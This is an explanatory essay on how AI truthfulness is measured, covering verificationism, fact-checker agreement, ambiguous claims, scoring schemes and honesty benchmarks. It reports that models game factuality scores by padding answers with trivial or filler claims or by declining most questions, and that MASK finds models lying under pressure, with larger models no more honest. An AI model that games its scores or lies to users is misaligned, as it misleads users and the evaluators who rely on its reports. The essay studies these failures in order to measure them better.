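In the 1920s and 1930s, a group of philosophers and scientists called the Vienna Circle denied that untestable statements have any factual meaning. A. J. Ayer made this view, verificationism, famous in English with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). On his account, a sentence states a fact only if some possible observation would be relevant to its truth. He exempted logic and definitions, so "all bachelors are unmarried" still counted as true. But he applied the requirement to moral judgements and concluded that they express feelings and are neither true nor false.

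Philosophers could not find a version of verificationism that excluded nonsense and kept science, so testers cannot rely on it to show that throwing out untestable statements loses nothing. If a sentence is meaningful only when observation can prove it conclusively, "all copper conducts electricity" is meaningless, because nobody can test every piece of copper. Ayer therefore proposed a weaker rule, which counted a sentence as meaningful if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply alone.

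Every statement passes this version of the rule. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this page is white" together imply that the page is white. The premise alone does not imply this, so "The Absolute is lazy" passes. Ayer revised the rule in 1946, but the logician Alonzo Church showed three years later that the revised version also failed.

The rule also seems to fail its own test. No observation counts for or against it, and it isn't true by definition. Some defenders replied that it was only a proposal for how to use the word "meaningful", but then anyone is free to reject it.

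W. V. Quine made a deeper objection in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that we test statements against evidence together, not one at a time. Suppose a surveyor measures Everest at 8,700 metres. This counts against the accepted height only if the equipment works, the software has the right model of the earth's shape, and the surveyor was standing on the summit. Anyone who wants to keep the accepted height can reject one of those assumptions instead. Munn, Magee and Arora apply Quine's point to AI in *Truth machines* (2023). They argue that facts have to fit into a larger theory, and that the facts alone don't determine which theory.

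A verdict on a single claim therefore always depends on other beliefs, such as the belief that an encyclopedia is reliable. Those beliefs are secure enough to take for granted when checking Hillary's date of death, but the verdict on a claim that a tax cut created jobs may depend mostly on which economic model the checker accepts.

The failure of verificationism supports the limited conclusion that an untestable statement can still be true or false. Julius Caesar either had more than 50,000 hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon or he didn't, although nobody will ever find out which. What people can test also changes. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about 30 years scientists were working it out from starlight. These examples don't show that every value judgement or vague statement is true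 or false, which philosophers still dispute. But a checker who finds no test for a statement should label it "untested" rather than "false".

### The dispute over human fact-checking

Journalists who check politicians' statements faced these problems long before AI researchers did. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused these journalists of treating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one, and of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, so that politicians can't genuinely disagree about them.

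Suppose a governor says, "My tax cuts created 50,000 jobs, and they will create 50,000 more." This contains a number, a cause and a prediction. If a fact-checker rates the whole sentence "half true", readers can't tell which parts the fact-checker found true.

Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that this case rested on flawed premises. She argued that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, so their selection was as biased as the selections they criticised. She also argued that fact-checkers' agreement with each other is a sign that they are accurate. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well. He added that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims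 about the future or about the causes of social and economic events.

Amazeen's point about sampling is relevant to how common the bad practices are, but not to whether they are bad. Checkers can fix two of them, by splitting the governor's sentence and by waiting to see whether the new jobs appear. The claim about the cause is harder, and Uscinski's objection still holds there. He is also right that agreement among checkers doesn't prove accuracy, although frequent disagreement would prove that someone was wrong.

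Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, measured how much two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, agree. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. The abstract of an earlier draft, which a blog reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), gave their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. This measure removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

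κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters would agree 25 percent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agree 64 percent of the time. In the published version, Lim reported that the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths. Most of their disagreements were over statements in between.

*Fact checking fact checkers* (2023) found much more agreement between fact checkers. It covers articles that four organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. Of 749 matching claims, 69.6 percent had identical ratings. After the researchers allowed for minor differences, only one conflict remained.

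Some of the differences between Snopes and PolitiFact ratings came from their scales. According to Penn State, Snopes has a five-point scale with "Mixture" in the middle, while PolitiFact has six points, including "Half True" and "Pants on Fire". Other differences came from the wording of the claims. A program matched a claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, which Snopes rated "True", with a claim that only one person died that day, which PolitiFact rated "False". These ratings don't contradict each other.

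The two studies are compatible, because the 2023 one covered claims that fact-checkers had debunked, which are often plainly false, and Lim also found good agreement on plain falsehoods. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president. The Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false. Fact-checkers thus seem fairly consistent in judging whether a statement is false, but less so in judging how false it is. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and noted that editors' standards may drift over time.

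### When people disagree because the wording is unclear

Some disagreements are about what a claim means. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) studied claims that people had labelled differently despite having the same evidence. One such claim is "The king of Cambodia does have power." According to the evidence, the king has no political power under the constitution, but the word of one revered king, Norodom Sihanouk, carried much influence. The claim is false if "power" means political power, but may be true if it means influence.

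Staliūnaitė and Vlachos asked people to rewrite each claim so that the evidence clearly supported it. A second person then judged the new version and revised it if necessary, for up to three rounds. The claim about the king became "The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence". The claim "You can get held back in 7th grade" was limited to "certain countries". About half the claims needed only one edit.

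People often stopped reading the evidence too early. When they had to correct the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get, 15 percent wrote that platinum is the highest and 6 percent wrote multi-platinum, although the evidence later mentioned a diamond award. A single revision can therefore look careful and still be wrong.

Disagreement came from inconclusive evidence as well as unclear wording. Of the 1,501 claims in the collection, 403 were originally labeled "ambiguous" and 562 "unsubstantiated", which means that the evidence didn't answer the question. People found these two labels hard to tell apart, so the split is approximate. The collection consists mostly of claims that had caused unusually strong disagreement, so it can't show how common ambiguity is in ordinary text.

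A language model trained on these examples produced a successful rewrite 72 percent of the time, according to human reviewers. Such rewrites can help a reader understand why a claim is disputed. But they would be a bad basis for a truthfulness score, because they are designed to agree with the evidence, not to capture what the speaker meant. A chatbot that told a user that the king of Cambodia governs the country would get credit for a much more careful statement that it never made.

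### Leaving statements out, or grading them

The simplest response is to leave statements with no agreed test out of the score, as VeriScore does with opinions and advice. The remaining claims are easier to judge, but the omitted ones may matter most to the user. A chatbot can also raise its score by rewording a false claim as advice, such as by replacing "This supplement prevents altitude sickness" with "You should take this supplement." Publishing the share of omitted sentences would at least make this change visible.

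Evans and colleagues suggested that when evaluators can't settle a question, they could judge how confidently a system answers it. In their example, a system would be negligent to state flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. It could give that as its reading of the evidence if it added that many people disagree. One reader objected that people also argue about which questions are controversial, so the evaluators would still have to take sides.

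Grading is another option. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors posted a draft protocol for "counting microlies", which had not made it into the paper. It uses the paper's formula for falsity with an exponent of four:

penalty = (1 − accuracy)⁴.

The author wanted one definite falsehood to count for more than four statements that are each 75 percent true, and described the choice of four as a best guess. If a complete falsehood counts as a million microlies, as the name suggests, the penalties are:

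| Accuracy | Microlies | Statements that add up to one complete falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 3,906 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 62,500 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 316,406 | about 3 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

This works well for statements that are nearly right. If a chatbot predicts that a bus will arrive "around 2 pm" and it comes at 2.15, an accuracy of 0.75 might be fair. Few people would want four such answers to count as much as one lie.

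The fourth-power penalty works badly when accuracy means the probability that a statement is true, which is how Evans and colleagues define it for clear statements. Suppose a chatbot names the birthplaces of four obscure climbers, and evaluators think each answer is 75 percent likely to be right. The four answers get a total penalty of 15,625 microlies. On average, one of the four is wrong, and evaluators who looked up the answers would give that one a penalty of a million microlies. The chatbot's penalty is 64 times smaller because the evaluators don't know the facts. To avoid this, they could raise each possible distance from the truth to the fourth power, and then average the results by probability.

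The paper averages an ambiguous statement's accuracy over listeners' interpretations, which raises the same problem. If half of listeners understand a statement in a way that makes it true and half in a way that makes it completely false, its accuracy is 0.5 and its penalty is 62,500 microlies. If the evaluators calculate the penalty for each interpretation before averaging, the penalty is 500,000 microlies. The second method seems fairer, since half the audience has come away with a complete falsehood.

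### Several raters and written rules

Testers can also ask several people to judge a statement and publish how they voted. A reader learns more from a five-to-five split on whether the king of Cambodia has power than from a single label, especially if the raters explain what they took "power" to mean. Averaging the votes into one score would lose this information.

A large majority can still be wrong. One reader commenting on the summary by Evans and colleagues pointed out that a truthful AI built by the same methods in the sixteenth century would have recommended leeches for a fever. The result also depends on who the raters are. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with 40 English-speaking workers, who ranked its answers partly by how truthful they were. Munn and colleagues argue that instructions for this kind of work are often vague, so workers rely on their own judgement in borderline cases. Hiring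 more people with a similar background would make the average rating more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

Another reader doubted that any institution, even a decentralised one such as Wikipedia, can stay free of political bias on questions where it doesn't quickly become clear who was right. People can argue for decades about why one social group earns more than another, whereas they can quickly see whether software runs or crashes. A reply from the paper's side was that people would ask AI systems many questions that don't depend much on political controversies, such as whether a doctor has experience in a particular field. That limits how much political bias can distort a score, though it doesn't help with the political questions.

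Written rules can make raters more consistent. The discussion of Evans and colleagues includes two PolitiFact ratings. PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot as false, and Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" as half true. A reader complained that PolitiFact had been strict with Trump and lenient with Biden, since both statements are false if taken literally and exaggerated if taken loosely.

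A second reader argued that "whatsoever" rules out a loose reading, so Trump's statement deserved a somewhat larger penalty. This reader also ranked "can never spread it" as worse than "cannot spread it", while the first reader saw no difference. A rule that takes all universal statements literally would settle this argument and treat both politicians alike. It would also count "Everyone knows Everest is the highest mountain" as a falsehood, although it would mislead hardly any listeners.

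### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, one AI system argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a person or a third system judges. The hope is that exposing a bad argument is easier than finding the right answer alone. If one debater cites an outdated study, the other has a reason to point this out, so the judge needs less expertise.

Early tests of debate were discouraging. A reader of Evans and colleagues' paper recalled that Ought, a research organisation, had found it very hard to design rules that let the truth win when the participants aren't trying to find it.

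More recent experiments have gone better. In 2025, Salman Rahman and others had AI systems debate claims about COVID-19 and climate change in front of human judges who already held strong views on these subjects. The judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single AI system. On COVID-19, the gain was up to 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics. The human judges were still wrong about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for AI judges instructed to imitate people with such beliefs.

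These claims were controversial, but the researchers had answers to compare the verdicts with, so the experiment shows that debate can help people accept what the evidence already supports. The same kind of experiment can't show whether debate gives better verdicts on value judgements or contested concepts, because those have no agreed answers. Debate may still help identify what the disagreement is about. For example, two models arguing about whether expeditions exploit their workers might agree on the wages and differ only on the definition of exploitation. A checker could then publish a verdict on the wages.

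### True answers that mislead

Suppose a user asks a guiding company's chatbot whether its Everest trips are safe, and gets this invented reply:

> No client of ours died on Everest last year. Our guides have reached the summit 40 times between them. Hundreds of people climb Everest every year and come home safely.

All three statements are true, so factual precision is 1. But the first sentence implies that the company took people to Everest last year, when it took nobody. The second emphasizes a misleading total, because one guide made 38 of the 40 ascents and won't be on this trip. The third omits the people who died.

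A ban on literal falsehoods doesn't catch any of this, and it can penalise harmless language. The essay *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that truthful people constantly use metaphors without noticing. A checker who takes every word literally might reject "Everest towers over its neighbours" and accept the guiding company's reply.

*A criterion for deception* proposes that a speaker deceives a listener if the speaker could expect the statement to move the listener's impression further from what the speaker believes. By this definition, the company's reply is deceptive if the chatbot has the company's records and can predict how customers will react. This is a definition of dishonesty, since it depends on the speaker's beliefs.

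Testers could measure how misleading an answer is, without knowing what the system believes, by comparing readers' beliefs with the facts. For example, one group could read a chatbot's reply about a company's safety while another reads the company's full safety record, and both could then estimate a client's risk of dying. If the first group's typical estimate was 1 in 1,000 and the second group's was 1 in 100, the reply would have led readers to underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

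This would be slow and expensive, and the testers would have to choose which beliefs to ask about. Almost any statement makes some beliefs more accurate and others less accurate. The company's first sentence gives customers a true belief about last year's deaths and a false one about the company's recent experience. Someone has to decide which belief matters more, and that depends on what the customer needs to know.

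Software could also warn readers directly. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite. A second tool would add context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. For example, a note that the company ran no Everest trips last year would correct the first sentence. Both tools are only proposals, and the software would need access to the missing fact.

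### Does a narrow standard make misleading answers more credible?

Evans and colleagues deliberately limited their standard to negligent falsehoods, leaving out misleading truths. Some critics think such a standard could do more harm than good. One reader, commenting on their summary, imagined that without any standard, chatbots would produce so much nonsense that people would learn not to trust them. With a standard, prestigious institutions would certify chatbots that repeat approved opinions, and people would trust them more, even when those opinions were false.

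Other critics objected more specifically that if a system benefits from misleading people, a ban on false statements may only make it switch to other ways of misleading them. Without the ban, the guiding company's chatbot might claim that the company has never lost a client. Customers could look this up, discover the lie and become suspicious. With the ban, the chatbot would give the reply above, which is harder to recognize as misleading, and a truthfulness certificate would make customers less likely to question it.

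Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021) answered the first objection in *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online Q&A. They accepted that undue trust was a real danger, but were sceptical of leaving a problem unsolved for fear that people would become complacent. They argued that it is usually better to fix the problem and then deal with the new one, and that anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof. They also doubted that people would learn to distrust chatbots if the problem were left unsolved. Systems that constantly state obvious falsehoods aren't very useful, so companies already have a reason to avoid them, and human charlatans have devoted followers despite their record. The questioner replied that they now basically endorsed the project.

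This answer is convincing for accidental errors. Correcting a chatbot's wrong dates creates no incentive to mislead people in other ways, and the only risk is that users trust it too much on other matters. The answer is less convincing for a sales chatbot, because a ban on lies may lead the company to use misleading truths instead. Even then, the ban does harm only if the lies would have been easier to notice than the misleading truths. If misleading truths already worked better than lies, the company would use them with or without a ban.

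An experiment could measure how much a certificate changes people's trust. Testers could show two groups the same misleading reply, tell one group that the chatbot had passed a truthfulness test, and compare how many people in each group look for missing information.

Follow-up questions are a partial remedy. If asked "Did you take any clients to Everest last year?", a truthful chatbot would have to admit that the company didn't, or refuse to answer, which is itself suspicious. Evans and colleagues suggested that evaluators could train a program to ask such questions automatically before a system's release, so that this doesn't depend on customers. The program could check whether the chatbot gives direct answers about what it left out, without having to decide whether the first reply was misleading.

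## Does a higher score mean a more truthful system?

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more truthful system. A chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers with trivial truths, writing very little or declining most questions, even if it gets no more facts right. When researchers rebuilt five training methods meant to make models more factual, they found almost no significant improvement on one small model, and changing how they measured the answers affected the scores more than the training did. A system that knows more also isn't necessarily more honest.

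### Padding an answer with trivial truths

Suppose a chatbot writes a biography of Tenzing Norgay with 20 claims, and a checker finds support for 10 of them. The biography's factual precision is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50. The chatbot then adds ten claims such as "Tenzing was a person" and "Tenzing had parents". All ten are true, so precision rises to 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67, even though the ten unsupported claims remain and the reader has learned nothing new.

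Testers introduced F1@K so that models couldn't score well by saying very little, but it makes this problem worse. With K = 20, the same padding raises the score from 0.50 to 0.80, because the trivial claims also count towards recall.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that real models can exploit this. They trained models to write biographies in two bad styles. One style consists of facts that are true of almost anyone. The other repeats easy facts in different words and lists several alternatives when the model is unsure. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core:

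| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal style | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher with trivial facts than Mistral did with normal biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact about a person before repeating it can help.

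Core selects which of the extracted claims to check. It keeps claims that follow from the original text, and never keeps two if one implies the other. Among the sets of claims that meet these conditions, it picks the one with the highest total weight. A claim *c* has the weight

w(c) = the lowest value of −log P(c | h),

where each *h* is a statement that is true of nearly everyone in a biography, such as "Tenzing is a person" or "Tenzing exists". A claim that is 99 percent likely given such a statement has a weight of 0.01, while one that is 1 percent likely has a weight of 4.6. Claims that simply follow from one of these statements drop out altogether.

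The weights also stop a model from getting credit for covering every possibility. A model that has no information about how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and tails. Splitting that statement gives two claims, one of which is true, so precision is 50 percent. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so precision is 0.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and padded them with sentences in the two bad styles. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

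Core relies on other language models to judge whether one claim implies another and how likely a claim is, and Jiang and colleagues don't expect it to stop every trick. It also lowered the score of normal answers to medical questions from 83.4 to 71.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels to compare these scores with, so it's unclear which score is more accurate.

### Five training methods on one model

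Jiang and colleagues trained models to game the score on purpose. Developers who train a model to raise a factuality score could end up with similar behaviour by accident.

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published training methods to see whether their gains were real. They first followed each original set-up as closely as they could. None of the five reproduced its published results in full:

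| Method | What the training encourages | What reproduced | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with high factual precision | More accurate biographies than standard training | No loss of helpfulness (a judge preferred its answers 38% of the time, not 51%) |
| FactAlign | Answers with an above-average F1@100, and supported sentences within them | The released model's lead over its original (2.7 points) | A gain after retraining |
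| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals rather than wrong answers | Higher accuracy on the questions it answers | The published level of reward during training |
| FactGRPO | Many supported claims and few unsupported ones | A small rise in precision | The large rise in precision, and more supported claims |
| FAITH | Answers that reflect what the model seems to know | Small gains on two of four question sets | Refusals (it almost never declined) |

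KnowRL's accuracy gain on SimpleQA came from refusals, because the published figure leaves out declined questions. Before training, the model declined 51 of 500 questions and got 9 of the other 449 right, which is 2.0 percent. After training, it declined 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right, which is 5.7 percent. False answers fell from 440 to 33, so the model did become more truthful, but a reader of the published figure might conclude that it had learned more facts.

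The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns only when p is above two-thirds. A small model rarely has that high a chance of being right about SimpleQA's obscure facts.

FactAlign's released model provides the best evidence of a real improvement. Its answers averaged 12.0 unsupported claims instead of 14.7, and 32.4 supported claims instead of 30.5. The total number of claims hardly changed, so making more or fewer claims can't explain the gain.

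Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They scored 490 biographies with VeriScore. They also applied a relevance filter, in which a language model identifies claims that don't address the request:

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
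|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant, both after relevance filtering. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, and FAITH's precision also improved.

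FAITH scored higher because its biographies were shorter. They averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the original model, because FAITH had learned from the short answers in quiz datasets.

Scores on short questions didn't improve much either. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18, while the other three stayed within two points of the original model's accuracy.

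### A reward that gives credit for filler

The method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. During training, a program extracts the claims from each answer, checks them against search results and calculates

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × w.

Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The last term is meant to reward relevance, with w equal to 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

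In the released settings, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1 to the reward. Suppose the first biography of Tenzing, with 10 of 20 claims supported, wins the comparison. Its reward is 10 ÷ 21 + 0.1 = 0.58. If the model pads the biography with ten true claims about the history of Nepal and loses the comparison as a result, the reward still rises to 20 ÷ 31 = 0.65.

Filler claims are true claims that don't address the question. Amatya and colleagues first trained without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model from that run wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 on the same term. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the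 training with the relevance term, answers with more filler still earned higher rewards.

About two-fifths of the long answers from each method that produced them contained filler claims. It's less clear that training caused this. The published averages imply that FactGRPO's biographies contained about 1.1 filler claims each, compared with 1.4 for the original Llama model. On a second set of requests, Alpaca-Fact, the figures were 4.4 for FactGRPO and 4.0 for Llama. The formula rewards filler, but the model doesn't seem to have learned to write much more of it in this short training run.

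The five rewards also differ in which answers they rate highly. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, the original Llama model's answers scored higher on FLAME's reward than the answers of the model trained with FLAME.

### How much the measurement moves the score

Amatya and colleagues changed one part of the measurement at a time and kept the answers the same:

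| Change in the measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Filter out irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check claims against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Take the target K from another group of models | F1@K moves by more than 0.1 |
| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10 to 78 percent |
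| Use another judge model on TruthfulQA | Up to a third of the labels change |
| Extract the claims a second time | More than half of the answers get a different list of claims |

The first two figures cover only the methods that produce long answers, so they exclude FAITH. By comparison, training with FLAME, FactAlign or FactGRPO changed precision on biographies by at most 1.3 points.

Changing the evidence source affected the models' ranking as well as their scores. With web search, FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the original model. With Wikipedia, both had higher precision than the original, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Whether FactGRPO improved the model therefore depends on which evidence source the checker uses.

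To check VeriScore's accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They decided that 24 weren't claims at all. VeriScore sometimes extracts fragments, such as the bare titles of a singer's songs. Where the two researchers agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected.

Suppose VeriScore checks 100 claims and accepts 35, which is about the precision of the original Llama model's biographies. If these error rates apply, about 34 of the accepted claims and 23 of the rejected ones have support, so the real precision is about 57 percent. This estimate is rough, because the two researchers agreed on only 78 percent of the verdicts and the error rates exclude the claims they disagreed on. But it shows that a model could gain many points by writing claims whose support is easier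 to find, without stating fewer falsehoods.

The relevance filter was correct on 99 percent of the claims it kept but on only 55 percent of those it removed. The true share of answers with filler is therefore probably lower than two-fifths, and the filter lowers precision by more than it should.

### What the original papers can say in reply

Chen and colleagues can reply that nobody has yet repeated their experiment at full length. They trained the whole model for about 3,700 steps, while Amatya and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters for 400 steps. Amatya and colleagues accept that their result shows only what the method achieves with a tenth of the training.

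The published gains were much larger. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9 to 47.1 percent. Averaged over six sets of requests, precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims rose by 23 percent, so shorter answers can't explain both increases.

Filler could explain part of it, but Chen and colleagues had already noticed this problem. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They added the relevance term to prevent this. They reported that a judge model preferred the final model's answers to the original's more than half the time, so it is unlikely that most of the answers had drifted off the subject.

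They also used their own faster version of VeriScore for training and the standard version for the final test, which they offer as partial evidence that the model hadn't just learned to score well with one judge. This is weaker evidence that the model hadn't learned to add filler, because neither version checks relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another safeguard, which combines a penalty for long or repetitive answers with a reward for general quality. A length penalty reduces the score a model can gain from padding, but if it is too strong, it could push the model towards answers as short as FAITH's.

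The other original researchers have similar replies. FLAME's reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes. They retrained FactAlign without part of its original training data, and the FactAlign paper had found no gain without that part. They also left out FAITH's final step, which looks up information. The published gains averaged about 10 points with that step and 1.2 without it.

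Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the shared model and used four English test sets, so they could have missed small improvements. Their study doesn't confirm most of the published gains, but it doesn't refute them either. To settle the matter, someone would have to repeat the full training and count only claims that are both supported and relevant.

### Knowing more without lying less

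Factual precision can't show whether a false statement is an honest mistake or a lie. The MASK benchmark separates the two.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For most of their 1,500 scenarios, the test works like this:

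1. The tester asks a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no matters, the tester also asks two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. In a separate conversation, the tester puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful.
3. A judge model works out which position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions.

*MASK*, a guide to software that runs the test, gives the example of a man who committed voter fraud by faking requests for absentee ballots. The tester first asks the model neutrally whether he did it, then starts a second conversation in which the model is his communications officer and must protect his reputation. The model has lied if it answered "yes" the first time and now denies the fraud, but it is honest and merely inaccurate if it believed all along that he was innocent.

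The honesty score is 1 minus the share of scenarios in which the model lies. Among ten prominent models in early 2025, that share ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. A separate accuracy score compares the model's beliefs with the facts.

Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). Larger models knew more and, if anything, lied more. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models give consistent answers more often and so count as having more beliefs that they can contradict. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, a post by the same researchers, reports weaker but still negative correlations for other versions of the honesty score. The safer conclusion is that greater size didn't make models more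 honest.

Ren and colleagues tested the objection that a model playing a communications officer is only following instructions. They took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies matched their labels in 84 percent of cases, so it could usually tell that it had said something false. Anthropic, which has used MASK scenarios in its own research, avoids the question of intent by treating the contradiction as a fault whether it is called a lie or an inconsistency.

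How evasive answers are counted matters more for interpreting the scores. A model that evades every question gets a perfect honesty score. Ren and colleagues defend this because such a model has told no outright lies, but they accept that some evasive answers mislead by omission. In Scale Labs' *MASK*, a ranking based on 500 unpublished scenarios, evasive answers and missing beliefs make up about 25 to 35 percent of results, depending on the model. A model with an honesty score of 95 percent may therefore have stated its belief in only 60 to 70 percent of the scenarios.

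### Newer honesty scores

Some newer models lie much less on this test. In Scale Labs' ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72 percent, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95 percent when it could reason before answering. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview also reached 95 percent in 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped to 90 percent. Gaps of this size are hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues' automatic scoring agreed with human labels on only 86 percent of 150 examples.

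Other recent models still lie often. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most of the models compared scored around 45 percent, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found large differences in honesty even between models of similar size and accuracy, and found that better reasoning did not guarantee a more honest model. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent study, tested seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computing power, and most of the models were about as honest as the old downward trend predicted, or less honest. Two models that were among the most accurate were much more honest than the trend predicted.

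Researchers have also raised honesty without teaching a model new facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. The best method raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 54 to 81 percent. The gains were largest when the model lied about well-known facts or facts in its instructions, and smaller when it made up statistics.

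A good score on single questions may not carry over to longer tasks. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' honesty scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game that requires deceiving other players, and found no significant relationship. GPT-5 had a high honesty score but was about average as an impostor. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a moderate link, and lying when a game's rules call for it is different from lying to a user.

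## What have these measurements shown about systems in public use?

Newer chatbots make fewer factual errors than the ones they replaced, and newer AI agents more often report when they haven't done something. The measurements are much less clear about how often today's chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI published an error rate for ChatGPT in August 2025, but used a different test for two of its main models in 2026. Outsiders can't sample people's private conversations, so they write their own questions, and their results depend heavily on those questions.

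### ChatGPT's error rate in August 2025

Most tests start with questions that researchers wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a test that used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web as they answered. A judge model, also with web access, then extracted factual claims from the answers and checked them for minor and major errors.

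OpenAI published the first three columns of figures below for two new models and the two they replaced. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
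| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The average gpt-5-thinking response contains 7.2 correct claims, which are 95.5 percent of its claims, so it contains 7.2 ÷ 0.955 = 7.5 claims in total. If each claim independently has a 4.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.955^7.5, or 71 percent. The other 29 percent of responses would contain at least one error, six times the published share of responses with a major error.

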